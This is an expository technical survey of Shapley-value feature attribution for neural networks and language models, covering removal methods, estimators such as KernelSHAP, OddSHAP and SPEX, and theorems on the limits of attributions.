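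Kumar and colleagues reject both main options. Conditional removal requires a model of how the features relate in each of the $2^d$ coalitions, and its results depend on which redundant features the explainer includes as players. For example, if a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, then each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.375 for the input (1, 1). Adding a player C that always equals B raises A's value to 0.417 and gives B and C 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. The model and its predictions haven't changed, but A now seems more important than B and C combined. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore differ just because they included different redundant features.

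Kumar and colleagues object that marginal removal tests the model on impossible inputs. If a dataset includes two features and their product, replacing the product independently means it no longer matches the two features, and the model has learned nothing about such cases. They cite a demonstration that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real data but behaves fairly on the spliced inputs that Kernel SHAP uses.

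Marginal removal suits someone who wants to know how a network works, but it may test the network on unrealistic inputs, where its outputs are meaningless. Conditional removal keeps the inputs realistic but mixes the network's behaviour with patterns in the data. The two methods give the same result when features are independent, but neighbouring words and pixels are not.

### Masked text and grey patches

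The problem of impossible inputs is severe for text and images. If an explainer hides half the words of a review by marginal removal, it fills the gaps with words from an unrelated review, and the result is mostly nonsense. Deleting the words instead leaves fragments. Covering half a photograph with grey squares produces a picture unlike anything in an ordinary training set. Lundberg and Lee describe a milder approach in which LIME, an earlier method, replaces a superpixel with the average of its neighbours, but this still leaves flat regions with artificial edges.

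When part of an input is removed, the network's output may reflect the strangeness of the altered input as well as the missing content. If grey squares make an image network more likely to predict "crossword puzzle", every patch of a dog photograph will gain credit for "dog" partly because it covers a grey square. Frye and colleagues saw a related effect with handwritten digits. Under marginal removal, which replaces missing pixels with pixels from other images, most of the attribution came from coalitions that included nearly all the pixels, because the network could not recognize a digit when more of them were replaced. Tests that check an attribution by deleting the top-ranked words or patches have the same weakness.

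In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions. It must predict what happens when someone changes the input (agreement), and the network's training must have covered changes of that kind (validity). An attribution based on grey patches would be invalid for a network that had never trained on them, even if the attribution predicted their effects perfectly.

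One proposed remedy is to train the model with masks. Steerling-8B, a language model trained this way, is a kind of masked diffusion model, which learns to restore words that a mask token has replaced. The share of masked tokens varies from none to all, so the network learns what to predict when a position carries no information. Its developers measure a token's importance as the drop in the output's logit when the mask replaces that token alone. The same mask could also replace the tokens left out of each coalition in a Shapley calculation. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

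Validity is a sensible minimum requirement, but it doesn't settle the dispute about copied features. Suppose we train a network to predict $x_1$ from the copied-feature data, randomly masking its inputs during training. It will learn to use $x_2$ whenever $x_1$ is hidden, so the Shapley values will be 0.25 and 0.25. The credit for $x_2$ now reflects what the network does on masked inputs, but it might still use $x_1$ alone when both features are visible. Requiring validity also limits post-hoc explanation, because a network trained without masks needs further training before it can be explained validly, and the explanation then describes the retrained network.

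### Which players and which output

Shapley attribution also requires choosing the size of the players, from single pixels or tokens up to patches or sentences. Sarpong and Commey add that the players for a large language model could be whole documents, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) or retrieved passages. They warn against comparing attributions across these levels without explaining how the smaller units form the larger ones.

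Adding up the values of small players does not reliably give the value of the larger player they form. In the example with A, B and C, B and C get 0.375 as a single player, but their separate values add up to 0.333. The size of the players also affects how strange the masked inputs are. Hiding one token of a word that the model splits into several can leave a non-word, whereas hiding a sentence usually leaves readable text. But a value for a whole sentence cannot show that the word "not" was decisive. Vision has a similar trade-off. The neighbours of a hidden pixel usually reveal what it was, while a large patch may cover both an object and its background.

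The model output to explain is also a choice, as the earlier comparison of logits and probabilities showed. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines whether attributions agree across three outputs of a logistic regression: the log-odds, the probability and the yes-or-no decision. Suppose the log-odds of "spam" are −2 with no words present, "winner" adds 3, and "today" adds 1. The decision is "spam" when the log-odds are above 0.

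| Output explained | "winner" | "today" | Share for "today" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Probability | 0.61 | 0.15 | 20% |
| Decision (1 for spam, 0 otherwise) | 1 | 0 | 0% |

"Today" raises the network's confidence but never changes the decision, so each row correctly answers a different question.

A language model that writes a paragraph has no single class score to explain. One solution is to hold the original answer $y$ fixed and calculate how likely the model is to write it when only the coalition's part of the prompt is present:

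$$v(S)=\log p(y\mid x_S)=\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x_S)$$

Here $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the answer's tokens before it. Because Shapley values are linear, a prompt word's attribution for the whole answer is the sum of its attributions for the answer's tokens. The method requires access to the model's probabilities. It explains the answer's exact wording, so a coalition gets a low score if it leads the model to give the same answer in other words.

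The alternative is to let the model write a new answer for every coalition and score that answer by its similarity to the original. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses a second model to convert each answer into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between that vector and the original answer's. This tolerates rewording, but the attributions depend on what the second model treats as similar. For example, a diagnosis and its denial share most of their words and might receive a high similarity score.

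### When the output is random

Language models usually sample each token from their predicted probabilities, so the same coalition can produce different answers and different scores. Naudot and colleagues examine which axioms still hold under this randomness. Efficiency fails if the explainer reruns the model each time the formula calls for a coalition's value. In the previous section's example, "not" alone scored −1, and the Shapley values were −3 for "not" and +1 for "good". The calculation uses the score for "not" alone twice, once when "not" joins first and again when "good" joins after it. If the second run returns −1.4 instead of −1, the value for "good" becomes +1.2 and the values sum to −1.8, although the review scored −2.

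Naudot and colleagues prove that symmetry and the dummy axiom still hold, but only in a weak sense. The symmetry proof covers two words whose measured contributions are exactly equal, and the dummy proof covers a word whose measured contributions are all exactly zero. When outputs are random, a word that has no effect on the model's probabilities will rarely meet that condition, so it will usually receive a small attribution by chance. They do not consider linearity because they never combine games.

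Storing the first score for each coalition and reusing it restores efficiency, and therefore all three axioms. But as Naudot and colleagues note, the explanation then makes the model look less random than it is. Another set of stored scores could give different attributions that also add up exactly. Averaging several runs for each coalition makes the values steadier but does not guarantee the exact total if the explainer draws new runs for every use. The failure of efficiency is less serious than it sounds, because the errors average zero and the expected attributions still add up correctly. Readers can also tell from a gap such as the missing 0.2 that the scores are noisy, which storing them would hide.

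### A checklist for reports

Since each of these choices can change the numbers, Sarpong and Commey propose that any study using attributions should state ten things:

1. the model, its training and the exact output explained;
2. the players, and any grouping, clipping or smoothing before display;
3. the baseline, or the data that supplied it;
4. the value function, such as marginal or conditional;
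5. how the study chose or sampled coalitions;
6. which axioms the method satisfies and which it does not;
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the estimated error;
8. whether the attributions change when someone randomizes the model's weights or the data's labels;
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. the known weaknesses that apply to this case.

The list is a proposal by two researchers, not an agreed standard, and following it does not make an attribution faithful. It has no separate item for whether the network was trained on the kind of removal the study used, although readers can usually work this out from the first and fourth items together. The list mainly helps readers see when two studies that seem to disagree have measured different things.

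Sarpong and Commey use a credit-risk example to show how short such a report can be. The model is a set of decision trees, the output is the probability of default, and the players are 14 columns of a table. Removal is marginal, using 1,000 reference samples from the training data. Under the tenth item, they disclose that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and warn that marginal removal understates their joint effect.

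## Computing Shapley values for large networks

An exact Shapley calculation needs the value of every coalition, and each extra player doubles the number of coalitions. An image divided into 16 patches has 65,536. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) note in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* that a vision transformer typically divides an image into 196 patches, which form about 10⁵⁹ coalitions. Exact calculation is feasible only for small inputs, such as a 14-token review with 16,384 coalitions. For much larger inputs, researchers have to estimate Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, and they use the small cases to check their estimates.

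In this section, accuracy means how close an estimate is to the exact Shapley values of a given value function, so a more accurate estimate does not correct a poor baseline.

### Sampling orders of arrival

Permutation sampling averages each player's marginal contributions over randomly chosen orders instead of all of them. One order of $d$ players takes $d+1$ runs of the network, including one for the empty coalition, and gives one marginal contribution for each player.

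The contributions in each order add up to the correct total, so efficiency holds however few orders the explainer draws, and sampling only causes error in how the total is split. In the "not good" review with a score of −2, "not" contributes −1 in one order and −5 in the other, so an estimate from a single order always differs from the true value of −3 by 2. An average of 100 random orders is typically off by about 0.2, and halving that error takes four times as many orders.

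Following each order with its reverse improves the estimates with little extra computation. Each order credits the effect of an interaction between two players to whichever arrives second, so averaging an order with its reverse splits the effect equally, as the Shapley value does. If a network had no interactions among three or more players, a single order and its reverse would give exact values.

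### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP obtains the same values by fitting an additive model in a weighted regression:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<d}\pi(S)\Big[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

subject to the condition that the attributions add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. With four players, the kernel $\pi$ gives each coalition of one player a weight of 0.25, each coalition of two a weight of 0.125, and each coalition of three a weight of 0.25.

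For "not good", the only coalitions in the sum are the two single words, which have equal weight. The regression finds two numbers that add up to −2 and are as close as possible to −1 and 3, the scores of "not" and "good" alone. Since −1 and 3 add up to 2, which is 4 too high, the best fit subtracts 2 from each, giving −3 for "not" and +1 for "good".

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) treats the question tokens and image tokens of a vision-language model as players. It points out that the Shapley kernel gives more weight to very small and very large coalitions, where the effect of a single player is easiest to see. With 196 patches, all the coalitions of 98 patches together receive about a fiftieth of the total weight given to single patches.

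In practice, the explainer runs the network on a sample of coalitions and fits the regression to the results. The estimates approach the exact values as the sample grows to include every coalition. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy on decision trees. However, the sampling method they compared it with estimated each feature separately, whereas permutation sampling can use a single ordering to update the estimates for all features.

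A later comparison favoured permutation sampling. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, counted how many evaluations each method needed to match the accuracy of their own estimator on tabular news, census and bankruptcy data. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000, permutation sampling 300 to 1,000, and permutation sampling with reversed orders 200 to 500. Images require many more evaluations. Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 to converge for a transformer with 196 patches.

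### Why it helps to sample coalitions in pairs

KernelSHAP improves considerably if the explainer also evaluates the complement of every sampled coalition, the set of players that the coalition leaves out. In the comparison by Jethani and colleagues, this paired sampling cut the number of evaluations to between 250 and 1,000. For years, paired sampling was a rule of thumb without a general justification.

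Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, supplied the proof. Write $S^c$ for the complement of $S$. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}.$$

| Coalition | $v$ | Odd part | Even part |
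|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| "not" | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| "good" | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| "not", "good" | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the odd part, "not" contributes −3 and "good" contributes +1 regardless of which joins first, so these are the Shapley values. In the even part, each word contributes 2 if it joins first and −2 if it joins second, which averages to zero. The same cancellation happens in every game. Each contribution a player makes to a coalition can be paired with its contribution to the coalition of all the other players left out of the first. The Shapley formula gives both contributions the same weight, and in the even part they cancel because they are equal in size and opposite in sign.

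Fumagalli and colleagues proved that with paired sampling, the regression separates into one fit for the odd part and another for the even part. Mistakes in fitting the even part therefore cannot affect the attributions. KernelSHAP's additive model thus gives the same attributions as a larger model with a term for every pair of players, without having to fit those terms. Earlier proofs covered only the pairwise case, while theirs covers interactions of any size.

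The proof does not guarantee that pairing reduces the error, because half of the runs go to complements and the explainer draws only half as many independent coalitions for the same number of runs. In the experiments, though, paired sampling did better than unpaired sampling on every dataset.

### What 100 evaluations per player buy

OddSHAP, the estimator that Fumagalli and colleagues built on this result, fits only the odd part. It samples coalitions in pairs and trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict their values. It then uses the trees to select the strongest interactions among odd numbers of players, such as three or five. Finally, it fits a regression with a term for each player and each selected interaction, and computes the Shapley values of the fitted model.

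Its closest competitor, RegressionMSR, also starts with decision trees, whose own Shapley values are quick to calculate exactly. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, explain the method through the linearity axiom. If $\hat v$ is the trees' approximation of the value function, then

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(\hat v)+\phi_i(v-\hat v).$$

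RegressionMSR calculates the first term exactly and estimates the second from the sampled coalitions. When the trees fit well, the remainder $v-\hat v$ is small, and so is the error in estimating its Shapley values.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators on eight tasks, explaining 30 predictions in each with about 100 evaluations per player. Two of the tasks used deep networks on inputs small enough to calculate Shapley values exactly. In one, DistilBERT, a small language model, classified 14-token excerpts of film reviews. In the other, a vision transformer (ViT) classified images divided into 16 large patches, and 1,705 evaluations covered 2.6% of the coalitions.

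| Estimator | Mean squared error, DistilBERT | Mean squared error, ViT | Average rank over eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.62 |
| Trees without correction | 36 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.00 |
| LeverageSHAP (KernelSHAP with better sampling) | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.25 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.50 |

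OddSHAP ranked best overall, but RegressionMSR had lower error than OddSHAP on both deep networks. The other six tasks used decision-tree models, so the overall ranking is weak evidence about which estimator to use for a language or vision model. Another method in the benchmark assumes that five or more players never interact. It beat OddSHAP on tabular cancer data but had about 35 times OddSHAP's error on DistilBERT, which suggests that interactions among many tokens matter in deep networks.

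OddSHAP's mean squared error on DistilBERT corresponds to a typical error of about 0.007 per token on the scale of the network's output. That is accurate enough to find the most important tokens, but not to rank two tokens whose values differ by a few thousandths.

All these estimators fix their sampling scheme before evaluating any coalitions. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses earlier results to choose each new pair of coalitions. It maintains a statistical model of the value function, including the uncertainty about untried coalitions, and picks the pair that is expected to reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values the most. Averaged over 14 tasks, its error was lower than OddSHAP's at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes needed only about half as many evaluations for the same accuracy.

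However, ShapleyOG takes time to choose the coalitions, so OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner if one run of the network takes a hundredth of a second. ShapleyOG is faster once a run takes a tenth of a second, as it may for a large model. ShapleyOG also ranked worse on film reviews than on most other tasks, with an average rank of 2.9 at 256 evaluations and 1.7 at 8,192.

### Backward passes and paths

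The estimators described so far need only the network's outputs. Someone with access to its weights can use a much faster method, but it may not give the Shapley values of the original game.

DeepSHAP breaks the network into simple components, such as weighted sums and activation functions, whose Shapley values are easy to calculate. It runs the network on the input and on a reference input, then works backwards from the output. At each component, it divides the Shapley value by the change in that component's input to get a multiplier. It multiplies these along the connections, as in the chain rule for derivatives, to get an attribution for each part of the input. Lundberg and Lee state that this approximation assumes the input features are independent and the network is linear.

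DeepSHAP can differ from the exact Shapley values when the network isn't linear, even for a single neuron. Suppose the neuron's output is $\max(0,\,2x_1+x_2-2)$, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is 1 when both features are present and 0 for every other coalition, so the exact Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5. DeepSHAP splits the output in proportion to each feature's contribution to the change in the weighted sum $2x_1+x_2-2$, which rises from −2 to 1. Since $x_1$ contributes two of the three units, it receives 2/3 and $x_2$ receives 1/3.

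Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, gives the same answer for this neuron by another route. It moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The neuron stays off for the first two-thirds of the path. After that, its output rises twice as fast with $x_1$ as with $x_2$, which again gives 2/3 and 1/3.

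This integral is the Aumann-Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to games with infinitely many tiny players. If we cut each feature into a huge number of equal slivers and add the slivers in random order, almost exactly 40% of each feature is present once 40% of all the slivers have been added. The same holds for any other percentage, so nearly every order follows the straight line. A feature's value is the total contribution of its slivers.

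The two values differ because they describe different changes to the input. The ordinary Shapley value treats each feature as either wholly present or absent, and both features are equally necessary to the neuron. The Aumann-Shapley value treats the features as growing together in proportion, so the larger weight on $x_1$ matters. Which value is more useful depends on whether partial features make sense. They can for images, since a photograph at 40% brightness is still a photograph. They usually don't for text, since a point 40% of the way from a neutral token's vector to that of "good" usually doesn't correspond to any word.

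With enough steps along the path, Integrated Gradients computes its path-based attribution exactly, but this attribution generally differs from the Shapley value. DeepSHAP approximates the Shapley value itself, and running it again with the same reference won't remove the error.

Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP are appealing because they are fast. Jethani and colleagues explained a convolutional network's predictions for 1,000 photographs using one graphics processor. Integrated Gradients took 55 seconds and DeepSHAP six minutes, while KernelSHAP took 18 hours.

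### Networks trained to explain

KernelSHAP solves a new regression for every prediction. FastSHAP spreads the cost by training a second network, the explainer, to output the attributions directly. No one has to supply correct Shapley values for the training, because the explainer minimizes KernelSHAP's own objective, averaged over many inputs and classes:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{x,y}\,\mathbb E_S\Big[\big(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\big)^2\Big].$$

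Here $v_{x,y}$ is the value function for input $x$ and class $y$, the coalitions $S$ are drawn from the Shapley kernel, and $\theta$ is the explainer's weights. Jethani and colleagues proved that an explainer with enough capacity and data, and with attributions that add up correctly, would produce the exact Shapley values when the loss is at its minimum.

FastSHAP can make the attributions add up by dividing any shortfall equally among the players. If the explainer returned −2.5 for "not" and +1.1 for "good", the sum would be −1.4 instead of −2, so the correction would subtract 0.3 from each, giving −2.8 and +0.8. This never increases the overall distance between the attributions and the true values, but it can make an individual value less accurate, as it does here for "good". Jethani and colleagues omitted the correction from their image experiments, so those attributions need not satisfy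 efficiency.

After about two and a half hours of training, FastSHAP explained the 1,000 photographs in just over two seconds. The researchers could not compute exact values, so they checked how removing the top-ranked regions affected the classifications. Accuracy fell faster with FastSHAP's rankings than with KernelSHAP's. When they instead added the top-ranked regions first, KernelSHAP did slightly better than FastSHAP if both used the same value function. Neither test measures the error in the Shapley values.

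ViT Shapley, by Covert and colleagues, adapts FastSHAP to vision transformers. They first fine-tuned the classifier to handle missing patches, then trained a second transformer as the explainer. For an image with 196 patches, KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 evaluations to match the explainer's accuracy. The explainer also gave distinct maps for different classes, which addresses the problem that Rudin illustrated with the husky and the flute.

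They also proved that the average distance between the estimated and exact values is at most

$$\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal L-\mathcal L^*)},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the explainer's training loss, $\mathcal L^*$ is the loss that the exact values would achieve, and $H_{d-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}$, which is about 5.9 for 196 patches. The bound justifies the training method, because lowering the loss towards $\mathcal L^*$ forces the error towards zero. But users do not normally know $\mathcal L^*$, so they cannot use the bound to find out how accurate a particular explainer is. Since it covers only the average, an unusual image could also have a much larger error.

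Fan, Yang and Ma (2026), in *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization*, object that such an explainer describes the fine-tuned substitute, not the original classifier. They instead have the classifier itself output a value for every patch and class, and define each class's logit as the sum of its patch values. They train the network to predict the correct labels, as usual, and add a penalty whenever the values of a subset of patches do not add up to the logit the network gives when it receives only those patches.

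With this training, a vision transformer classified 76.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.0% for the standard version. A convolutional network improved from 75.3% to 76.3% but needed about 60% more computation. Each prediction comes with an explanation that requires no further computation, but how closely the patch values match Shapley values depends on how well the network has learned to satisfy the penalty.

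Fan and colleagues report that blanking out the pixels with the highest Shapley values reduced confidence more with their method and network than with ViT Shapley on a standard transformer (0.803 against 0.676 on their scale). The networks differed as well as the methods, and only theirs had been trained on masked images. Their method is also not purely post-hoc, because it changes the network that makes the prediction.

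### Long inputs

A film review of several hundred words has tens of thousands of word pairs, and far too many coalitions for any general estimator to cover well. Recent methods for such inputs rely on the observation that a language model's output often depends on a small number of strong interactions, most of which involve fewer than five words each.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for these interactions with a Fourier transform, which rewrites the value function as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of players:

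$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

The coefficient $F(T)$ measures how much the output depends on whether an even or odd number of the players in $T$ are present. SPEX assumes that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to mask, so that it can identify the groups with large coefficients from the outputs. It then computes the Shapley values with a simple formula that uses only the coefficients of groups with an odd number of players.

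With the paper's settings, SPEX needs about $3{,}840\log_2 n$ model calls for $n$ players. This is roughly 25,500 calls for 100 words and 38,300 for 1,000, an increase of only about 50% for ten times as many words. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately gave positive values to both "never" and "fails", whereas SPEX identified the double negative "never fails". On a question about a 128-sentence text, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

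Tens of thousands of calls still take a lot of compute for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by exploiting a further regularity. When a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups formed by dropping one word usually do too. This held more than 80% of the time in tests on film reviews and captioned images. Decision trees are good at learning such nested patterns, so ProxySPEX trains an ensemble of them on the model's outputs for randomly masked inputs and extracts the coefficients from the trees.

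ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX to predict the model's outputs equally well. The tests covered reviews and passages of 256 to 512 words, texts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. Explaining a 256-word review took 4,096 to 16,384 calls. Accuracy was measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output across random masks that the explanation predicts. ProxySPEX's $R^2$ was about 15% to 25% higher than that of LASSO, a linear regression that sets the coefficients of unimportant words to zero.

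Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of this comparison because its $R^2$ in earlier tests was below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average output. However, $R^2$ weights every coalition equally, whereas SHAP has to match the output exactly for the full and empty inputs. For "not good", SHAP's additive model has an $R^2$ of 0.43, but raising the base value from 0 to 1 while keeping the attributions at −3 and +1 increases it to 0.71. A low $R^2$ therefore shows that an additive model with SHAP's base value predicts masked outputs badly, which can happen even when the Shapley values are accurate.

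The main weakness of these methods is that they depend on the assumed pattern. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse. Similarly, any pattern that ProxySPEX's trees miss will distort its attributions. The uncorrected trees in the benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues are equivalent to ProxySPEX with all its interactions retained. These trees had about 12 times the error of RegressionMSR on DistilBERT and nearly five times its error on the vision transformer.

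Thies and colleagues combined the two approaches in ProxySHAP, which extracts interactions from the trees more quickly and can apply a correction like that of RegressionMSR. Across 54 datasets, its interaction estimates had lower errors than ProxySPEX's. The correction reliably improves the values of single players, but for interactions its sampling error grows with the number of players. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 players, unless the budget is very large. An explainer on an ordinary budget therefore has to use the uncorrected interactions from the trees when the input is a review of several hundred words.

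## What Shapley values provably cannot tell

Even exact Shapley values leave some questions about a network unanswered. Many people who use attributions want to know how a prediction would change if one feature changed a little. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would improve the decision, a task called recourse. A hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis, which would make the watermark a spurious feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that, for such questions, Shapley values and similar attributions are not guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

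The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness, also called efficiency, means that the attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity is narrower here than in the Shapley axioms. It requires only that, if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature receives the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, as do Shapley values with a fixed baseline or marginal removal. Conditional removal can violate linearity, as it did when it credited a copied feature that the model ignored.

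### One attribution, opposite behaviour

Suppose models A and B each take a single feature, with a value of 0.5 and a baseline of 0. Model A is $f(t)=2t$. Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 at $t=0.25$, then falls with a slope of −2, reaching 1 at $t=0.5$. Because there is only one feature, completeness fixes its attribution at $f(0.5)-f(0)$, which is 1 for both models. Yet raising the feature from 0.5 increases A's output and decreases B's.

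Conversely, suppose model C matches A above $t=0.4$ and stays at 0.8 below that threshold. A and C then behave identically near $t=0.5$ but have different attributions.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Attribution | Output at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The proof generalizes this example. A flexible model can behave in any chosen way near the input and vary elsewhere so that its average output over the baseline produces any chosen attribution. If there are other features, the model can ignore them, and by linearity the remaining feature gets the same attribution as it would alone. So for any two local behaviours a user wants to tell apart, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that have the same attributions.

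Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a hypothesis test. The user starts with a hypothesis, such as "raising this feature raises the output", and uses the attributions to decide whether to reject it. Specificity is the probability of keeping the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models with the behaviour in question. The theorem is

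$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

In the example, A and B both have an attribution of 1, so any rule based on the attribution must treat them alike. If the rule rejects the hypothesis with probability $p$ when the attribution is 1, its specificity is at most $1-p$ because of A, and its sensitivity is at most $p$ because of B. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a fair coin gives 0.5 for both, which is as good a trade-off as the theorem allows.

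The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that part of the baseline lies outside this neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple linear pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are. Continuous variation makes sense for the brightness of a pixel but not for a word, which is either in the review or not. But text has a similar problem. In "not good", the word "good" had a Shapley value of +1, although deleting it would raise the score.

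### Results for trained networks

The theorem covers the worst case, and training may rarely produce models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases, starting with families of models too simple for the theorem to cover. One such family is $f(t)=at^2-t$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the input is 1 and the baseline values have mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the slope at the input is $2a-1$ and the attribution is $0.4a-1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

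They ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including credit approval and the origin of wines, and three image datasets of handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test examples per network. To find the correct answers, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. In the recourse task, they used the attribution to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it. In the spurious-feature task, they used the size of the attribution to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

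SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On some of the tabular tasks, simpler methods did much better: the plain gradient (the slope of the output at the input), SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which here fitted a linear model to the network's outputs near the input). On images, every method was close to guessing.

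The tabular results are better evidence against SHAP than the image results, because some of the tabular tasks could be solved with other methods. The image tests were about single pixels, but the researchers had to estimate SHAP values by hiding groups of pixels. The poor image results may be due as much to the difficulty of the task and the coarse estimates as to Shapley values themselves.

The theorem also concerns a question that Shapley values were not designed to answer. Models A and B both output 1 more at the input than at the baseline, and the attribution of 1 correctly reflects this difference. Treating the attribution as a prediction about small changes is a mistake, and a real risk in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work on eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the survival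 result.

### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network on inputs chosen to answer it. For models A and B, one extra run at 0.6 shows which way the output moves.

They also work out how many runs it takes to detect a spurious feature. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to detect any change of at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature moves by up to $\delta$. With $n$ randomly chosen inputs, a simple test never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

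$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92% for one feature. For a watermark of ten pixels that may all change together, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. Because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, this brute-force method suits narrow questions about a few features but cannot replace an overview of the whole input.

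### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logic-based definition of feature importance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed from it. All other features are irrelevant, and changing the prediction never requires changing any of them.

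One of their examples is a classifier with two binary features:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

For the input (1, 1), the class is 3. Setting $x_1=1$ guarantees this class, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva treat all four inputs as equally likely and use the average class number as the value function:

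$$v(\text{none})=2.5,\quad v(x_1)=3,\quad v(x_2)=3.5,\quad v(\text{both})=3.$$

The first feature contributes +0.5 if it is added first and −0.5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second contributes +1 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its value is 0.5. Shapley values therefore assign all the credit to the irrelevant feature and none to the one that determines the prediction.

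One objection is that class numbers are often just names, so averaging them makes no sense. If the value function is the probability of class 3 instead, the Shapley values become 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, as one would hope. In the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) accepts that a change of this kind removes the problem for classifiers with more than two classes. It does not help with two classes coded as 0 and 1, because the average is then already a probability. Marques-Silva counted the failures in all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four binary features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one input. This happened in about one in ten combinations of function and input.

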